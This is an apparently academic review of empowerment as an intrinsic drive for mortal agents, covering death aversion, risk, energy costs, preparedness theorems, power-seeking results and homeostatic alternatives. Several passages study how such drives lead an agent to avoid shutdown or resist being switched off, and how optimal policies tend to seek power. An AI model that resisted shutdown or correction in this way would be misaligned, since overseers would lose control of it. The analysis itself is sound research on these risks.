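Terminal states have zero empowerment by definition, since no action there makes any difference. Salge, Glackin and Polani linked this to mortality in 2013, when they described empowerment as providing "a natural drive for death aversion". *Scaling Empowered Agents* reports that survival in Crafter was among the behaviours that emerged from maximising empowerment.

The 2014 experiments show the effect on a small scale. The agent lived in a world of blocks, eight long, three wide and seven high, with lava spreading from one corner every fifth turn. Contact with lava killed the agent, after which its commands had no effect, but it received no penalty for dying. Before each move, it simulated every available action, followed each with 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions, and counted the different positions it could reach. It then took the action with the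 highest count. Salge and colleagues watched about 50 trials, and the agent never died. It raised itself onto an island of blocks, dug a cave and sealed the roof, or held the lava back with a dam and a trench.

This is good evidence that the drive works when death is foreseeable. The agent had a perfect model of its world, in which nothing happened by chance, so it could tell which moves would be fatal. It never had to decide whether to accept a small risk of death for more room to move.

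*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes a similar argument about agents that do have goals. The 2026 paper considers an agent whose first move can take it to a room on the left, a room on the right, or permanent shutdown. Each room has two states that the agent can move between. The shutdown state leads only to itself, so an agent that enters it can no longer reach anything it might later want. An agent driven by empowerment would also avoid shutdown, without any assumption about its goals.

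A more fundamental doubt is whether death reduces variety at all. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that death ends all variation only in toy worlds. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and its matter can be arranged in many more ways than before. An agent that sought variety for its own sake should therefore find death attractive. Empowerment avoids this problem because it counts only variety that depends on the agent's actions, and a corpse cannot choose how it decays. Kiefer, who also co-wrote the embodiment paper, concludes that any drive towards variety needs a constraint of this kind and a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world.

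Zero empowerment does not always mean death, though. Someone in deep sleep has no more influence over the next ten minutes than a dead person does, so an agent that measured its control over ten minutes could not tell the two apart and might refuse to sleep. Suppose a tired agent has 2 bits of empowerment an hour if it stays awake, or 0 bits for eight hours of sleep and 3 bits an hour afterwards. Ignoring later nights, a discount factor of 0.9 per hour makes staying awake worth 20 and sleeping worth about 13. At 0.99, which gives the future more weight, staying awake is worth 200 and sleeping about 277, so the agent sleeps.

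### Does survival rise with empowerment?

The whole argument depends on inferring that more empowerment means more integrity from the premise that death means zero empowerment. This inference is not logically valid. The premise implies that an agent with some empowerment is alive now, but not how long it will live or whether an agent with 3 bits of empowerment is safer than one with 1. Christov-Moore and colleagues claim the connection only "in expectation", which allows for exceptions, but they do not specify which situations they average over.

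There is good reason to expect control and bodily needs to be connected in many cases, because control often fades before it disappears. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, describes an agent whose state includes its energy level and whose actions have less predictable results when energy is low. Hunger then reduces empowerment as ice did on the grid, where a success rate of 80% cut it from 2.32 bits to 1.20. Success rates of 60% and 40% would cut it to 0.55 and 0.15 bits. Such an agent therefore has reason to eat long before it starves.

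External danger can also lower an agent's empowerment, even when its body is undamaged. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge describe an agent on a narrow bridge in high wind. Its empowerment is lower at the edge because a gust is more likely to blow it off there and leave it unable to act.

A body that fails without warning gives no such signal. A phone works as well at 5% charge as at 95%, so its empowerment over the next minute would be the same at both levels and would fall only when the battery had less than a minute left. A skydiver without a working parachute can steer left or right and so has plenty of control over the next five seconds, but has none over the next five minutes. The agent in the lava world showed the same weakness. Lava had little effect on its behaviour until it began to cut off positions the agent could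 otherwise reach within 15 steps.

#### The room and the ridge

Even an agent that foresees the danger may accept it. Suppose it can settle in a safe room, where it has 1 bit of empowerment a step for ever, or on a ridge, where it has 3 bits a step but a probability $p$ of falling to its death after each one. Its reward is its empowerment, with a discount factor of 0.9. The room is worth

$$V_{\text{room}}=1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10$$

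On the ridge, the agent collects 3 bits and then, if it survives, faces the same prospect again. So $V_{\text{ridge}}=3+0.9(1-p)V_{\text{ridge}}$, which gives

$$V_{\text{ridge}}=\frac{3}{0.1+0.9p}$$

With no risk, the ridge is worth 30. The ridge and the room are worth the same when $p$ is about 22%, and below that the agent chooses the ridge. When $p$ is 20%, the ridge is worth 10.7, even though the agent can expect to last only five steps there and has about a one in ten chance of surviving ten. The agent judges its empowerment correctly and counts death as the loss of everything, but it still gets more total control from a short life on the ridge than from living forever in the room.

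#### The railing and the cliff

Empowerment can also reward the power to harm oneself, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* left health out of its calculation for this reason. Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and a railing blocks one of those directions. Walking into the railing has the same result as staying put, so the agent can reach four cells and its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. If the railing is removed and that move now takes the agent over a cliff, it has five possible outcomes, provided its sensors give one distinct reading when it is dead. Its empowerment then rises to 2.32 bits.

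Empowerment is still higher beside the cliff at longer horizons, but the gap shrinks. At two steps, the agent can reach nine cells beside the railing (3.17 bits), and nine cells or death beside the cliff (3.32 bits). At ten steps, the difference is only about 0.01 bits. In a world without accidents, the agent would never step over the edge, because it would have no empowerment once dead. But it would still slightly prefer a cliff without a railing.

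Salge and colleagues noticed a related effect in 2014. One of their agents could dig but not climb, so it could not have got out of any hole it dug. It stayed on the surface, but its empowerment still included the underground places it could have reached by digging. Salge and colleagues also mention a proposed remedy, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only states from which the agent could return to its starting state. By this measure the cliff and the railing score the same. But the remedy may be too strict for a mortal agent. An animal that has aged a day or eaten an irreplaceable piece of fruit can never return exactly to its earlier state, so whoever uses the measure must decide which differences matter.

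### Longer horizons and irreversible steps

Christov-Moore and colleagues anticipate some of this. They accept that maximising empowerment over a short time will lead to different behaviour from maximising it over a long time, and they recommend maximising it over several timescales at once. In their revision, they also stress irreversibility. They treat terminal states as the extreme case of a more common kind of step, one that permanently narrows the agent's range of futures. They describe worlds with such steps as non-ergodic, meaning that where an agent has been limits where it can ever go. An agent that has learned this from experience should avoid steps that lead towards death as well as death itself, and should turn down irreversible gambles even when they promise a large reward.

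A longer view does make the agent on the ridge more careful. For any discount factor $\gamma$, it prefers the ridge as long as

$$p<\frac{2(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the limit is about 2%, and at 0.999 it is about 0.2%. Measuring each state's empowerment over more steps also helps. If the agent stays on the ridge and random gusts kill it with probability $p$ at each step, it keeps only the fraction $(1-p)^n$ of its control over events $n$ steps away. With a 10% chance of death at each step, that is 35% after ten steps and 31% after eleven. The ridge's three-to-one advantage therefore disappears at the eleventh step, and an agent that measures its empowerment at least that far ahead scores the room higher.

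But even a patient agent has to trade survival against control. The room in the example is perfectly safe, unlike any real place. Suppose instead that the agent has a 1% chance of dying at each step in the room, and that it does not discount the future. Its total empowerment is then the number of bits per step multiplied by the number of steps it can expect to live. The room gives 1 bit per step for 100 steps, or 100 bits in all. The ridge gives 3 bits per step, so its total is higher as long as the risk of dying there is below 3% per step, three times the risk in the room.

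The argument does not show that empowerment keeps agents alive in all circumstances, but it is plausible that control usually helps a mortal agent to survive, because the ridge is an unusual place. More often, the things that increase an agent's control, such as food, tools, working limbs and an exit, also make it safer. An agent that needed to survive above all could treat health as a constraint, and maximise empowerment only among the options that keep its risk of death below some limit. Somebody would have to set that limit, and the homeostatic drive, rather than empowerment, would then be keeping the agent alive.

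The paper recommends using several timescales but gives no rule for combining them. An agent that weighs the next minute heavily will behave like the agent that stays awake, while one that looks only at the distant future may see little difference between its present options.

### What control costs in energy

Exerting control takes energy, just as staying alive does, but the original definition of empowerment does not account for that energy. An animal that can run to any of eight places within the horizon has 3 bits of empowerment, whether a run uses very little of its energy or nearly all of it. The continuous version of empowerment that Salge, Glackin and Polani described in 2013 does limit the power of the agent's actions. They chose this form of limit because it made the mathematics tractable, and they expected that real robots would need other limits.

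Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring empowerment per joule. Their measure is

$$\eta^{\star}=\sup_{p(a)}\frac{I(A;O)}{\mathbb{E}[c(A)]}$$

Here $A$ is the sequence of actions, $O$ the later observation, and $c(A)$ the energy the actions use. The supremum is the highest ratio the agent can reach or approach by varying how often it chooses each sequence. The agent may have more control at a lower ratio.

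The result depends heavily on which energy one counts. Suppose a robot can either wait, which uses no energy, or raise an arm, which uses 1 joule, and it can sense the arm's position perfectly. If it raises the arm half the time, it gets 1 bit for an average of 0.5 joules, or 2 bits per joule. If it raises the arm one time in ten, it gets 4.7 bits per joule, and at one time in a hundred, about 8. By this measure, efficiency rises without limit as the robot moves less often. If we also count 1 joule per step for running its computer and sensors, efficiency peaks at about 0.69 bits per joule, when the robot raises the arm 38% of the time.

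Takahashi and Hayashi are aware of this problem. For robots they recommend counting all the energy used during an episode, and reporting the idle energy separately from the energy that control adds. They prefer a curve to a single ratio. The curve gives the highest empowerment an agent can achieve within each energy budget:

$$\mathcal{E}(E_0)=\max_{p(a):\,\mathbb{E}[c(A)]\le E_0} I(A;O)$$

Empowerment per joule can be meaningfully compared only between agents with the same horizon, the same noise and the same rule for what counts as energy use. Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, provides a rough physical benchmark. At room temperature, the limit is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, far beyond any existing hardware. This work does not yet include measurements of empowerment per joule in a robot or an animal.

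For a mortal agent, the curve is more useful than the ratio. A shelter that offers 2 bits of control for 1 joule is more efficient than a hunting ground that offers 6 bits for 6 joules, but an agent that always chose the shelter might never find food. The agent should weigh the extra control against the extra energy, given how much energy it has stored and how it can get more.

Subtracting energy use from the reward can make death attractive. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, having its experience stop is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. Empowerment is never negative, so an agent whose reward is empowerment alone has nothing to gain by dying. But if its designer deducts half a bit for every joule, an agent with 0.3 bits of empowerment that burns 1 joule a step to stay alive scores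 −0.2 each step. If it expects no improvement, it would do better to die. Treating energy as a budget, or as part of the state the agent must manage, avoids this problem.

### Whether the value is the agent's own

A further objection comes from enactivism, a school of cognitive science which holds that creatures make sense of the world through the activity that keeps them in existence. Froese and Ziemke argued in 2009 that giving a robot a body is not enough for anything to matter to it. As long as an engineer decides what counts as good or bad, events matter to the engineer and not to the robot. For events to matter to a system, they argued, it must generate and maintain its own identity under threat, and regulate its behaviour according to how close it is to the limits of its existence.

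Guckelsberger and Salge ask whether an agent that maximises empowerment could meet these requirements. They concede that empowerment does not itself put an agent's existence at risk. The risk has to come from how the agent depends on its surroundings, as in the first two steps of the argument from embodiment. Given such a risk, they argue, empowerment is "sufficiently intrinsic". The agent can compute it from its own knowledge of what its actions do, without information about what its sensors mean to anyone else. Empowerment also refers back to itself, because an agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to go on doing so. They compare this with autopoiesis, in which a system keeps its own organisation constant.

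In their view, a single bodily variable would not be enough. A robot that is off may still have a full battery, so its energy reading would not indicate a problem, but its empowerment would be zero.

Guckelsberger and Salge make a reasonable case that what an agent values comes from the agent itself. Two robots with the same program but different bodies will seek different things, which the programmer need not know in advance. But a person still wrote the instruction to maximise empowerment and chose the horizon and the sensors. A strict enactivist could reply that the engineer has only gone from deciding what is good for the robot to deciding how the robot works that out. Guckelsberger and Salge accept that empowerment used in this way is not truly emergent. They suggest that it could instead help designers find environments in which self-maintaining agents arise without anyone programming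 the drive.

They also acknowledge that their argument assumes a boundary between agent and world. Empowerment can be calculated for any boundary, whether around a hand, a person or a person with a car, and the calculation does not determine which of these is the agent. A cell makes its own membrane, but it is unclear whether an artificial agent that emerged in such an environment would maintain a boundary of its own. Froese and Ziemke knew of no test for this outside biology.

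If the value were the agent's own, the agent might be harder for its owners to control. Guckelsberger and Salge note that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could not switch itself back on. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their revision, but answer that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be more willing to accept correction because they share some of our priorities. They offer no evidence for either comparison, and the second is hard to reconcile with the drive they propose, since being switched off takes away all of an agent's control.

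## Does control prepare an agent for needs it does not yet have?

An agent can stay alive today and still be unprepared for what it will need later. Salge and colleagues illustrate this problem with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they can say so without imagining their whole lives with and without it. Most would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than in prison. Salge and colleagues suggest that all these preferences reflect the value of being prepared. They propose empowerment as a measure of preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for an organism's future chances of surviving and reproducing. Either link could fail. For example, an agent might have many options but none that it will need.

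### Three hypotheses

Salge and colleagues divide the case for empowerment into three hypotheses. The behavioural hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms that act as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. An animal could do this by following a simpler rule with similar results. Researchers could test the hypothesis by using empowerment to predict what animals do, or by checking whether the situations people prefer also give them high empowerment. The Crafter study described earlier is weak evidence of this kind.

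The evolutionary hypothesis holds that bodily adaptation raises an organism's empowerment, because it is wasteful to have limbs whose effects the organism cannot sense, or senses that never register anything relevant to its actions. Fish that live in permanent darkness, for example, lose their eyes but could benefit from hearing, and even more from making sounds and listening for the echoes. The hypothesis could be tested by evolving simulated creatures for an objective other than empowerment and measuring whether their empowerment rises over the generations.

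According to the AI hypothesis, empowerment gives a machine a motive that is independent of any task but leads to behaviour useful for many tasks. The natural test is to let an agent maximise its empowerment, then give it a task and see how well placed it is to complete it. Salge and colleagues name one clear exception, which is that the agent will not seek out a goal state with low empowerment. They did not consider the evidence for any of the three hypotheses conclusive.

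For an agent with a body, the later task arises from a bodily need, such as hunger or cold. The question is therefore whether the AI hypothesis holds for these tasks.

### The centre of the reachable futures

Ji and colleagues have proved part of an answer. They describe a future by the share of time the agent spends in each state, with later moments counting for less. Each skill produces one such distribution, and $\mathcal{P}(s)$ is the set of all the distributions the agent could produce from state $s$. Their centrality theorem identifies potential empowerment with the radius of this set:

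$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{pot}}(s)=\min_{q}\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log_2\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another, and is also the score each action receives in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. In the formula, $q$ is the central distribution whose distance to the farthest reachable future is as small as possible.

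If we count only where each trail ends, the best centre for the hiker on the summit gives each of the eight villages a probability of 1/8. A trail that leads to one village for certain is then log₂ 8, or 3 bits, from the centre. All eight trails are equally far from it, and Ji and colleagues prove that the skills in any optimal set are also equally far from the centre.

The theorem can also be interpreted in terms of time. If the hiker picks a trail at random on each attempt, reaching a particular village takes eight attempts on average, whereas choosing the right trail takes one. Empowerment is the average logarithm of this ratio, which is again 3 bits.

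A state can be central in this sense without being in the middle of the map. Ji and colleagues placed an agent at the bottom of a hallway in a five-by-five grid, with a key at the top. Without the key, the agent could not enter the areas on either side. The agent that maximised potential empowerment fetched the key, walked back to the middle and stayed there. Nobody had given it a reason to enter the side areas, so it valued the key for the access it provided.

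### A guarantee for random rewards

To find out whether such a position helps with later tasks, Ji and colleagues imagine that the agent first learns a set of skills and then discovers how much reward each state carries. It picks whichever skill earns the most. If $Z$ is the skill, $S_+$ the later state and $r$ the reward, the average result satisfies

$$J(s)=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z \mathbb{E}[r(S_+)\mid s,z]\Big]\;\ge\;\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx 0.80$$

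with the information in nats. In bits, the agent is sure of at least 0.34 units of reward for each bit of effective empowerment. The rewards average zero, so an agent that had to choose its skill beforehand would expect nothing. $J$ is therefore the value of being able to wait and then choose.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that a choice between one skill and the average of all the skills is worth half the typical gap between their rewards, and that this gap grows with the distance between their futures. The second shows that skills can carry much information about the future only if their futures lie far from the average. An empowered agent's skills therefore lead to futures that are far apart, and the best of these futures has some value.

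This argument assumes a finite number of states and rewards that favour no state or combination of states, so each state's reward is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero. In the simplest version, the variance of each draw equals the number of states. The agent must also already have its skills and be able to tell at once which one suits the new reward. The argument therefore does not cover an animal that has to learn to dig for water after it becomes thirsty.

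The guarantee is loose even when all these conditions hold. With eight villages and rewards scaled in this way, being able to choose the best village is worth about 4.0 units, but the bound guarantees only 1.0. With two villages, the choice is worth 0.80 and the bound guarantees 0.34. Ji and colleagues found in small simulated worlds that the bound was most informative when the agent had strong control over a few distinct outcomes.

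### Where the guarantee fails

A lower bound does not rank states, so the more empowered of two states can prepare an agent less well. Suppose an agent in one place can always reach either of two huts, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. In another place it can aim for any of three huts, but it reaches the right one only 80% of the time and otherwise ends up at one of the other two, which gives it 0.66 bits. If each hut's reward is an independent draw with a standard deviation of 1, the agent can get an average reward of 0.56 in the first place and 0.59 in the second. Ji and colleagues make this point with a success rate of about 77%. At that rate, the less empowered place is better only because they scale up the rewards when there are more huts, but a slightly higher rate, such as the 80% used here, makes the scaling unnecessary.

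The failure is more serious in continuous worlds. A robot that can place its hand at any of a million distinguishable points within a millimetre of some position has about 20 bits of empowerment. If the temperature changes by no more than a degree per centimetre, no two of these points differ by more than a fifth of a degree, so this control barely helps a cold robot get warm. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can grow without bound while the differences in any smoothly varying reward shrink towards zero. Noise of the kind Jung and colleagues added keeps empowerment finite, but it solves this problem only if it blurs together outcomes whose differences don't matter to the agent's needs.

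The guarantee can also vanish in a finite world when rewards favour some directions over others. A prisoner who may choose any of a thousand identical cells has almost 10 bits of empowerment. That choice would be worth a good deal if the cells differed in value at random, but it is worth nothing if all that matters is whether the prisoner is inside or outside. To prove the general result, Ji and colleagues multiply the bound by the square root of the reward's smallest variance in any direction. This factor is zero if there is any direction in which the reward never varies.

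### Thirst is not a random reward

An animal needs the same few things every day, including water, food and warmth. Some of these needs are more urgent than others, since a person can live for weeks without food but only for days without water. Most places in a landscape have no water, however easily the animal can move among them.

In this example, a corridor one cell wide and ten cells long leads away from a large open field on a grid. The only spring is in the corridor's last cell. The agent has the usual five moves and measures its empowerment over two steps. The table compares three places. For the random reward, each cell has a value drawn independently from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the agent collects the highest value it can reach.

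| Place | Cells within two steps | Empowerment | Average value for a random reward | Water within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the field | 13 | 3.70 bits | 1.67 | No |
| Middle of the corridor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 1.16 | No |
| At the spring | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.85 | Yes |

The field is about twice as good as the spring for a random reward, but it is useless for a thirsty agent. The three places have the same empowerment ranking in both cases. The nearest cell with 3.70 bits of empowerment is 11 steps from the water.

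But thirst also differs from Ji and colleagues' rewards in a way that favours empowerment. In their theorem, missing a reward has no further consequences, whereas an agent that dies of thirst loses all its control. If the agent's state includes its store of water, the spring therefore contributes to its empowerment. Suppose the agent can go 30 steps without drinking. If it looks two steps ahead, it will notice the danger only when it has two steps to live and is at least 11 steps from the spring. If it looks a dozen or more steps ahead, it can see its options disappearing in time to turn back.

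For this to work, the agent must know that thirst kills and where the water is. Once it knows both, a homeostatic drive that monitors its water store would send it to the spring with much less calculation. Empowerment is more useful for needs the agent cannot foresee, such as those caused by an injury it has never had or a food shortage in a place that has always had plenty. An agent that has no idea what it will need is in roughly the position the theorem describes, where it has no reason to prefer one future state over another and the best preparation is to have a wide choice of them.

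### Averaging over possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure preparedness through goals instead of bits. The quantity they call POWER is the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of how well an optimal agent could do from a state:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

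$V^*_R$ is the largest discounted sum of rewards the agent can obtain starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward it gets for being in $s$, and the factor in front keeps the result finite.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. If an agent can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Death has zero empowerment but positive POWER, because a random reward function is as likely to assign the highest reward to death as to any other state.

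Turner and colleagues then ask which choices suit most goals. Imagine an agent that cares only about where it ends up. One branch of its path leads only to destination A, and the other leads to a junction from which it can reach B or C. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the destinations in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is at B or C. The general theorem covers agents that maximise long-run average reward. If one branch contains a copy of the other's lasting outcomes, then for any reward function, at least as many redistributions of the rewards favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that discount the future, but it requires a closer match between the branches.

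If the only water is at A, however, the agent should go to A. The four redistributions that favour the other branch describe agents with different bodies. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues more generally that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about what that agent will do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be likelier than others. Evolution shaped the values of animals, and it did not choose them at random from the possible arrangements.

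The 2026 paper also points out that the count depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose a dead end leads to a vast closed region, which the paper calls Dreamland, where the agent can do nothing but count sheep. If every count is a separate state and the agent can move freely between them, most reward functions favour going in. A sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and stay out. But once an agent can judge that some states are equivalent, counting states no longer reliably predicts its choices. The thousand identical cells raise the same difficulty for empowerment.

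Even for random goals, the state with the most POWER may be the wrong place to go. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which moving north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and moving north-east leads to one with 2/3. But north is the best move for only a third of reward functions and a detour for most of the others. An agent that already knows what it needs should usually head straight for it.

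Turner and colleagues also criticise empowerment for looking only at the end of a path, which matters to an agent with more than one need. Suppose an agent chooses between two places to drink at noon and then between two places to sleep at night. In one landscape, each drinking place leads to only one of the sleeping places. In another, the agent can reach either sleeping place from either drinking place. It can reach two places at noon and two at night in both landscapes, so its empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon. Only the second landscape guarantees that it can have both the better water and the better shelter. Turner and colleagues note that counting whole paths would correct this, giving 1 bit for the two paths in the first landscape and 2 bits for the four in the second.

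Real animals rarely act optimally and never see all of their surroundings. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the analysis to a range of decision-makers, including some that learn from experience and some that choose at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that all such results are limited, because no notion of power that is useful for almost any goal can rank every set of options. In many situations, such a notion therefore doesn't predict what an agent will choose. The predictions improve when the agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

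### How many needs can the agent meet?

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment to the number of goals an agent can achieve. Their setting is a person with one of $N$ possible goals and a robot assistant that does not know which. If the robot's behaviour is fixed, it is simply part of the person's surroundings, so the same mathematics applies to an agent with $N$ possible needs. The link is goal revelation, which measures how much an observer could learn about the agent's goal $G$ by watching its path $\xi$. They prove that

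$$B(s)\;\le\;I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}(s)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is empowerment over whole paths, with feedback. The floor $B$ depends on how reliably the agent can achieve each goal. If it fails with the same probability $e$ whichever goal it has, then

$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. This assumes that every goal is equally likely, that no path achieves two at once, and that the agent does no worse than a random guess.

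An agent that can always meet any one of four needs must have at least 2 bits of empowerment. If it succeeds 90% of the time, it must have at least 1.37 bits. An agent with low empowerment therefore cannot be well prepared for many different needs. This connection is firmer than the one Ji and colleagues' bound provides, because it does not require needs to resemble random rewards.

But high empowerment does not ensure that an agent can meet any of its needs. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person has a board of seven switches and can flip one or none at each of three steps. Eight choices per step give 9 bits, but the switches do not affect any of the person's four goals. In an alternative arrangement, the switches are frozen and the person can reach every goal, but empowerment is only 3.70 bits. An agent guided by empowerment alone would therefore choose the first arrangement.

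Goal revelation would rule out the switchboard, but it doesn't measure whether the agent's needs are met. A faulty machine with two buttons might deliver food when the agent asks for water and water when it asks for food. An observer who knows about the fault can always tell what the agent wanted, so goal revelation is as high as if the machine worked, even though the agent never gets what it needs.

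These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random worlds of 50 states each. In every state, the agent had eight actions and five possible outcomes, all of them goals. States with higher empowerment usually had higher goal revelation too, but the same state ranked best on both measures in only 57.8% of the worlds. The same state ranked best on revelation and on the floor based on success in 41.8%. Because every outcome was a goal, the agent had no useless switches, and adding them could eliminate the agreement between empowerment and revelation.

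## Other drives that could keep an agent alive

Empowerment serves an agent's needs only indirectly, by keeping its options open. Several other drives also steer a mortal agent away from death, but they lead to different behaviour while the agent is safe. This matters for the argument from embodiment because, if another drive would work equally well, mortality gives an agent reason to have some such drive, but not empowerment in particular.

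### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

The most direct approach is to reward an agent for meeting its bodily needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as temperature or blood sugar. Each variable has a setpoint, its ideal value. The drive $D$ is the distance between the body's state and the setpoints, and the reward $r$ is the reduction in that distance:

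$$D(H_t)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_{i,t}|^{n}\Big)^{1/m},\qquad r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

Here $H_t$ is the state of the body at time $t$, $h_{i,t}$ is the value of variable $i$, and $h_i^*$ is its setpoint. The exponents $n$ and $m$ determine how quickly the drive grows as a need becomes severe. To match animal behaviour, Keramati and Gutkin require $n>m>1$.

With $n=4$ and $m=2$, an animal that is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water has a drive of √(81 + 1), or 9.06. A unit of food lowers the drive to √(16 + 1), or 4.12, so the reward is 4.93. A unit of water would lower it only to 9, for a reward of 0.06. If the animal were equally thirsty but not hungry, the same water would earn a reward of 1. Hunger therefore reduces the reward for drinking, much as it suppresses sexual behaviour in real animals. The second and third units of food earn rewards of 2.71 and 0.41. A fourth would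 take the animal past its setpoint and earn a reward of −0.41.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close to the setpoints as possible, provided it discounts the future. In discrete steps, the reason is a line of algebra:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})\big]=D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}D(H_t)$$

The agent cannot change $D(H_0)$, its drive at the start, so it can raise the total only by lowering its later deviations. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, so only the first and last states matter. An agent that nearly starved and then ate just before the end would score as well as one that had eaten regularly.

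The drive can also make an agent act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received a cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agent learned the same response, since warming up early reduced its total deviation. But it learned this by repeatedly experiencing one disturbance to one variable. Unlike empowerment, the drive gives an agent no reason to prepare for a need that it has never had and that no setpoint represents.

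A homeostatic agent also has to learn its limits without dying. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that knew nothing about its body and could move one internal variable up or down by one unit per trial. It started 30 units from the setpoint and never went more than 40 units from it in a million trials. Among 100,000 such agents, each followed for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units. The agents could always step back and no deviation was fatal, but if the limit of survival had been 50 units, at least one agent would have died.

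The formula also has no term for death. Suppose a predator instantly kills an animal whose variables are all at their setpoints, and the model leaves them there. The dead animal's drive stays at zero for ever, a better score than any living animal could achieve. Unlike empowerment, the formula needs an addition to prevent this. A designer can either treat death as a large, permanent deviation or specify separately what counts as being alive. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) does the second, defining a "viability zone" of bodily states within which the animal is alive.

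Later work has made the bodies more realistic. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) extends the theory to continuous time and to a body whose state changes even when the agent does nothing, so the agent must keep regulating itself. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses the theory to explain why dopamine responses to salt depend on its taste and on whether the animal lacks sodium.

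Other studies test how an agent should handle competing needs. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) found that an agent with a separate network for each of four needs did better than an agent with a single network. All four networks received the same information about the surroundings and all the bodily levels, but each was rewarded only for its own need, and the agent added their outputs to choose an action. In 2023, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi used an agent's bodily state to select which of several policies controlled it. Christov-Moore and colleagues report that this worked better than standard methods and better than selecting policies based on everything the agent observed. The advantage grew in more complex environments.

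### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, dispense with setpoints. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that agents act so as to spread themselves over as many future paths as possible, where a path is a sequence of actions and states. The agent maximises

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(A\mid s_t)+\beta\,\mathcal{H}(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

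The first entropy, weighted by $\alpha$, measures how varied the agent's choices are. The second, weighted by $\beta$, measures how uncertain the next state is once the agent has chosen. An agent that always does the same thing earns nothing from the first term, however many options it has. So the hiker who seeks occupancy has to walk the trails instead of standing on the summit all day, as potential empowerment would allow.

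The two drives also treat chance differently. Ice lowered an agent's empowerment on the grid from 2.32 bits to 1.20. An agent that picks among the five moves at random has 2.32 bits of action entropy with or without ice, so with $\beta=0$ the ice itself makes no difference to it. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, a random move on the ice is worth 3.44 bits, because the 1.12 bits of unpredictability are added to the action entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative $\beta$ would give something closer to empowerment.

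#### Why the agent avoids death

In their model, a dead agent has only one available action, doing nothing, which always leads to the same state. Both entropies therefore stay at zero. Since entropy is never negative, no state can be worth less than death, and the agent avoids death without any reward for survival.

This also explains why such an agent can be very predictable in an emergency. When $\beta=0$ and outcomes are certain, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\gamma V^*(s')/\alpha)$, where $V^*(s')$ is the highest value obtainable from the state the action leads to. Suppose eight of nine actions are fatal, and the ninth leads to a state where all nine actions are always safe. At $\gamma=0.5$, the agent takes the safe action only 53% of the time. At $\gamma=0.9$, it chooses a fatal action about once in 50 million times.

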